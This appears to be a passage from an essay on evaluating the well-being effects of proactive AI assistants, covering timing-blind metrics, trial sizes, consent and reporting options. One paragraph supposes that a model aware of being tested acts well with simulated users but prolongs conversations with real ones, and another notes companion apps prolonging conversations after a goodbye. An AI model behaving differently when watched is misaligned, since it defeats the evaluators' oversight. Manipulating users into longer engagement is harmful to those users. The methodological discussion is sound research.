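| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| First sign that the user is at risk | Turn 2 | Turn 2 |
| Assistant suggests a crisis line | Turn 2 | Turn 9 |
| Number of times it does so | 1 | 1 |
| Average rating of its replies | 4.2 out of 5 | 4.2 out of 5 |
| User's symptom score afterward | 12 | 12 |
| Safe? | Yes | No |

A test that keeps only the three middle rows of results, meaning the count, the rating and the symptom score, has to give both conversations the same verdict. One of the verdicts must be wrong. In symbols, the problem exists whenever there are two conversations τ and τ′ for which

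φ(τ) = φ(τ′) but S(τ) ≠ S(τ′)

where φ is the summary that the test keeps and S is whether the conversation was safe. Dutta and Kandala call this temporal safety non-identifiability. The proof takes one step. Any scoring rule that uses only φ gets the same input twice, so it gives the same output twice. More conversations don't help, and neither does a better judge, because the information is no longer there. A rule that includes some randomness can't guarantee the right answer for both conversations either.

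The argument applies even more directly to unsolicited contact. Suppose two assistants send the same 56 check-ins over four weeks, one between 9:00 and 19:00 and the other between midnight and 4:00. A judge that reads only the text of the check-ins will score the two assistants equally.

The proof is sound, but Dutta and Kandala acknowledge that it is modest. It shows that a summary can't certify safety when safety depends on something the summary leaves out. It doesn't show how often two such conversations occur, or that every current test has this flaw. OpenAI's 40-turn test tracked how responses changed as a conversation grew, and SIM-VAIL, an automated audit of chatbots, tracks risk turn by turn for up to ten turns. One of SIM-VAIL's lead researchers told the University of Oxford that a single overall score can't capture safety, partly because safety depends on how a conversation develops.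 By contrast, Morrin reports that Anthropic published overall rates for conversations of about 15 turns.

The second premise is therefore only partly true within a conversation. It is better supported for the hour at which an assistant writes and how often, and for effects on people over months.

### A check on 131 conversations

Dutta and Kandala also tried a temporal measure on real data. They used transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Experts had labeled 110 of the 131 conversations as high quality and 21 as low quality.

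They compared two ways of finding the poor conversations. Per-turn scoring measured the share of the therapist's turns that were questions or reflections, both of which good practitioners use often. The temporal signal measured whether the client argued against change more in the second half of the conversation than in the first.

| | Poor conversations caught | False alarms among good ones |
|---|---|---|
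| Per-turn scoring, whole conversation | 19 of 21 | 55 of 110 |
| Temporal signal, whole conversation | 7 of 21 | 13 of 110 |
| Either one, whole conversation | 19 of 21 | 55 of 110 |
| Per-turn scoring, first half only | 13 of 21 | 22 of 110 |
| Temporal signal, first half only | 9 of 21 | 25 of 110 |
| Either one, first half only | 14 of 21 | 35 of 110 |

Dutta and Kandala describe the temporal signal as more selective, which is true at the thresholds they chose. About 35 percent of the conversations it flagged were poor, compared with 26 percent for per-turn scoring. But using both methods on whole conversations gave the same counts as per-turn scoring alone, so the temporal signal flagged no conversations that per-turn scoring had passed. When applied to only the first half of each conversation, the temporal signal caught fewer poor conversations and raised more false alarms than per-turn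 scoring. Combining the two methods on first halves caught one more poor conversation than per-turn scoring alone but also raised 13 more false alarms.

Per-turn scoring also does better on a comparison that doesn't depend on the thresholds. Given one poor and one good conversation picked at random, it ranks them correctly 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.8 percent for the temporal signal and 50 percent for guessing.

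The data don't support the view that tests miss many failures because they discard timing. The logical argument still holds, since it doesn't depend on these data. But a regulator deciding whether to require timing tests needs to know how often the missing information matters, and it made little difference in these conversations.

The check was also a poor test of the idea. Per-turn scoring had an advantage because it counts therapist behaviors that are closely related to the experts' judgments of quality. There were only 21 poor conversations, the therapists were human, and the researchers evaluated the thresholds on the same data they used to set them. Most importantly, the labels describe the quality of the counseling, not whether help came in time. A better check would have clinicians label conversations with AI assistants for late or badly timed responses.

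A record of the order of events can show what went wrong in a session. Both methods flagged a session about asthma, but only the record over time shows that the client stayed neutral until the therapist told them to give up their dog of twelve years, then argued against change four times in a row. Both methods missed a session about drinking that had 37 neutral replies in a row, and one about smoking in which the client's early motivation faded. Researchers therefore still have to know which pattern to look for, even when they keep the order of events.

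### Following people as well as transcripts

Morrin proposes that safety tests report when the first warning sign appears, how the risk builds and whether the chatbot keeps offering help. Researchers could measure, for example, how many turns usually pass before the first high-risk cue under different settings. They should also compare short tests with long, realistic conversations, since a model that does well for five turns may not do well for two hundred.

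Transcripts alone can't show whether timing helps or harms users, because two people can write the same words in very different states of mind. Morrin suggests asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track the participants' sleep and behavior. The urge to continue is a useful measure for trials of follow-up questions because it might reveal a problem before the person loses sleep.

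For severe harm, Morrin recommends that clinicians report episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to, and that consenting patients donate transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and other health records. The reports could show which harms occur and roughly how often, which researchers need to know to decide how large a trial should be. They can't establish that a chatbot caused an episode, because nobody randomized the patients' use of it.

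In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), some of them at Google, argue more broadly that the field should treat a model as an intervention and measure its effects on people, much as behavioral scientists would. Validated questionnaires already exist for loneliness, attachment, mental workload and well-being, and researchers have recently adapted some to measure dependence on chatbots. Software can also estimate a person's score from what they write, but Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates only weak approximations.

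Participants in trials have to use a chatbot on a schedule, many drop out, and those who know researchers will read their conversations may talk differently. People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't. Field studies avoid some of these problems but are less able to isolate causes.

Simulated users are the cheapest way to study long-term use. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents as therapists for simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. The patients' simulated thoughts and feelings changed as therapy went on. They argue that current safety benchmarks often miss risks that develop over time. Real patients may respond differently from simulated ones.

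These proposals mainly concern conversations. A test of unsolicited contact also needs a record of when the assistant could have contacted the user but didn't, and transcripts don't contain that information.

### Rare harms need very large trials

The check-in trial needs only 28 users to detect a modest change in job searching. It could never detect a rare harm such as a psychiatric crisis. Suppose that over three months 1 in 10,000 people without proactive messages have a crisis, and messages raise this to 2 in 10,000. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the number of people needed in each group is

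n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with messages. This gives about 235,000 people per group, or 470,000 in total.

| Risk without messages | Risk with messages | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.3 million |

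Randomizing each person many times doesn't help, because a three-month outcome still gives only one result per person.

Finding enough people is not the main obstacle for the largest companies. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and 470,000 is less than 0.05 percent of them. A doubling of risk would also be important to find, because among 100 million users it would cause 10,000 additional crises every three months.

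Measuring the outcome is harder. Researchers would expect about 24 crises in one group and 47 in the other. If 10 percent of each group stopped answering, the researchers would not know what had happened to 23,500 people per group, which is roughly a thousand times the difference of 23 crises they were looking for. Health records would help, but only for people who agreed to share them and only for crises that led to treatment.

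Most companies should therefore start with harms that are common enough to measure, such as lost sleep, regret after a late conversation and lower mood. A trial of a few hundred people could detect these, and they matter even if they never lead to anything worse. But companies shouldn't treat them as a reliable early warning of rare harms, because nobody has shown that the messages that make people lose sleep are also the ones that contribute to crises.

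Another option is to study people at higher risk, which takes fewer participants but is harder to justify ethically. If their risk is 10 in 10,000 and messages double it, 23,500 people per group are enough.

### Products that change during the trial

A three-month trial of dots that began at launch would have ended on 29 December 2026. Forlini reports that by the start of December, OpenAI had begun sending different tasks to different models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, and had released two newer models. A critic might object that it would be unclear which version of the product the trial had measured.

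A trial that spans several versions of an assistant would measure the average effect of the versions people had during it. As long as both groups run at the same time, an update or a change of season doesn't favor either of them. If the trial instead compared users in October with users in December, either change could skew the result. The main difficulty is applying the result to the next version, which may message users more often or at different hours.

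Companies can reduce this problem by logging the model version at every decision point and checking whether the effect changed after an update. They can also repeat a short trial of immediate effects for each major version, since 28 days and a few dozen people may be enough. For long-term effects, a company could keep a small group of consenting users without proactive messages for a year or more, replacing those who leave. This would show whether the product as a whole was helping people, even if no version lasted long enough for its own trial.

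Frequent updates also weaken tests with simulated users, because a newer model may be better at recognizing that it is being tested. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognizes a test might end conversations promptly with simulated users but prolong them with real ones. Trials with real people in the ordinary product are less exposed to this problem.

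### Randomizing people who may come to harm

A trial measures harm by exposing some people to it. If each group had 235,000 people and messages doubled the risk of a crisis, about 24 people would have a crisis because they were assigned to receive messages. Depressed, lonely or very young users may be especially at risk.

Whether a trial of message timing is acceptable depends on what would have happened without it. If an assistant already messages all its users, researchers can randomly assign some of them to fewer messages, and nobody receives a message because of the trial. Participants are then no worse off than other users unless they miss something useful, so everyone should still get urgent warnings. Researchers need a much stronger reason to run a trial that sends messages the product would not otherwise send, such as check-ins after 21:00, because they are responsible for any harm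 those messages cause.

Consent has to be specific. Participants should know that the timing of the assistant's messages will be randomized, what the researchers will record, and how to leave the study without losing the product. A clause in the terms of service isn't enough, because few people would learn from it that they were in an experiment. Asking for specific consent will make the sample less typical, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, but that is a smaller problem than experimenting on people who never agreed.

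Excluding minors and anyone in crisis from the trial protects them from its risks, but it also means the trial produces no evidence about them. The company might then release the feature to these users based on results from healthy adults. To avoid this, it could keep the feature off for anyone the trial excluded until tests with simulated users and a clinically supervised study suggest that it is safe for them.

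The trial also needs a rule for stopping early. If researchers check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop whenever the difference between the groups reaches the usual 5 percent significance level, they will stop about 14 percent of the time even when the messages have no effect. That would be too many false alarms for a drug trial, but it may be acceptable for a feature that sends shopping tips, because the checks can catch harm sooner. Stopping rules work well only for common problems, though. Halfway through the large trial, researchers would expect about 12 crises in one group and 24 in the other, which is barely enough to justify stopping. Someone outside the product team should therefore also review each serious incident as it happens.

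### When the same data can increase use

An experiment that measures how a late message affects sleep can just as easily measure how it affects minutes of use. Suppose a trial finds that a message at 22:30 adds nine minutes of conversation and reduces sleep by six minutes. Given that result, a team responsible for users' well-being would stop sending the message, while a team responsible for growth would send it more often.

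When Pulse appeared in 2025, Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called it "a new feed to scroll". OpenAI had promised the opposite in its announcement, but outsiders can't check such a promise without data on how the product affects people.

Avoiding welfare trials would not prevent this misuse, because companies can already run experiments on engagement. But a company could use a micro-randomized trial to learn when people find it hardest to ignore a message, which it can't learn from an ordinary A/B test, so these trials need their own safeguards.

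The researchers should preregister the welfare outcomes by publishing, before the trial, what they will measure, how they will analyze it and how much harm would count as a failure. Otherwise, a company that finds no improvement in sleep could instead report that people opened the app more. Preregistration doesn't stop the growth team from using the data later, so an outside group could hold the detailed records under a contract that forbids the company to train or tune its products on them.

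Transluce's evaluation is a partial precedent for independent access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how their apps differ from the versions that most evaluators test. Transluce published its transcripts and a template of the legal agreements. It also evaluated Meta's models, but did not name Meta among the companies that signed an agreement. A timing trial would require more trust, because outsiders would have to control the randomization and collect information from real customers.

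### What the tests would cost

Paying 1,200 people $200 each to take part in the three-group trial described earlier would cost $240,000, a small amount for a large AI company. The delay would matter more, because a three-month trial before release would have kept dots off the market until the end of 2026, while Meta's Muse was already available.

Safety researchers also have other demands on their attention. According to the system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI has determined that both GPT-6.2 models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. It would be hard to justify moving staff from that risk to study the timing of shopping tips. However, timing trials need different people, mainly behavioral scientists and statisticians.

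It makes more sense to test timing when a company launches or changes a product than to add timing tests to each model's system card. A model has no schedule of its own, and the same model can answer questions in one product and send unprompted messages in another. A company that released five models in a year but only one assistant would then have one product to follow instead of five sets of trials to run.

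### Three options

| | Testing before release | Monitored trial after release | Reporting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Uses simulated users, then runs a trial with a few hundred paid adults | Randomly delays or withholds some contact among consenting customers | Publishes when and how often the assistant writes, and what the company has tested |
| What it can detect | Common effects that appear within weeks | Smaller and slower effects, and rare harms if hundreds of thousands take part | Unusual patterns, but not their effects |
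| Main drawback | Delays release | Some customers encounter the harm first | Gives users little protection |
| Suitable products | Companion apps, products for minors | Widely used assistants that choose when to write | Tools whose users set the schedule |

Testing before release is most justified for companion apps, mental health chatbots and products for teenagers. Their users are more likely to be vulnerable, and companion apps' replies to a goodbye have prolonged conversations in experiments. Mistakes are also harder to undo. If a company discovers after a year that a companion's evening messages make people dependent, removing the messages may hurt the people who rely on them. A company making a product for teenagers would have to test it first with simulated users and adults. Because adults' reactions may be a poor guide to teenagers' reactions, it would then have to introduce the product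 slowly and under supervision.

For general-purpose assistants such as dots and Muse, a monitored trial after release is a better fit. The evidence of harm is too weak to justify holding back a useful product for months, but these assistants may reach so many people that even a small effect would matter. Companies often release features in stages, as OpenAI did with dots. Comparing Pro and Plus subscribers would reveal little, because people who pay $100 a month differ from people who pay $20. But OpenAI could have invited Plus subscribers to join a trial and randomly chosen which of them got dots first. Some would have waited a few weeks longer, and the company could have compared similar groups with and without a proactive assistant.

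The company would also need to decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. A sensible rule would be to reduce or withdraw the messages if a preregistered welfare outcome gets worse by more than a set amount, even if use rises. Without such a rule, the company may record the harm without acting on it.

Reporting is enough for tools whose timing the user controls, such as a daily summary at 8:00, and for products with few users. Companies could publish the number of unprompted messages per user by hour of the day, how often people mute the assistant, and how often it asks another question after the user says goodbye. Dutta and Kandala's reporting standard would usefully add the period over which the company assessed safety and the stronger claims that its evidence doesn't support. A company that had tested only single replies would have to state that it knew nothing about the effects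 of a month's use.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, offer a possible format, an "AI Nutrition Label" that summarizes how a model affects people. They scored ten models on 809 measures in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed good behavior in 68.7 percent of the evaluations that tested for it, but avoided bad behavior in only 53.1 percent of the evaluations that tested for that. The rankings also changed with the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each measure, so a single grade on a label could mislead buyers. No real people took part, so a label for timing would also need figures from a trial.

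Regulators could still use reporting to decide which products need a trial. They would have good reason to require one if an assistant sent a third of its messages after 22:00, or if the share of users who mute it doubled after an update. Such evidence would be a better basis for new rules than lawmakers had for break reminders, which no published trial appears to have tested in chatbots.

A product may also need stricter testing as it changes. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks began as reminders at times the user picked, and reporting would be enough for those. In its monitoring tasks, ChatGPT decides when to notify the user. A version that also decided what to monitor would be close to a dot.
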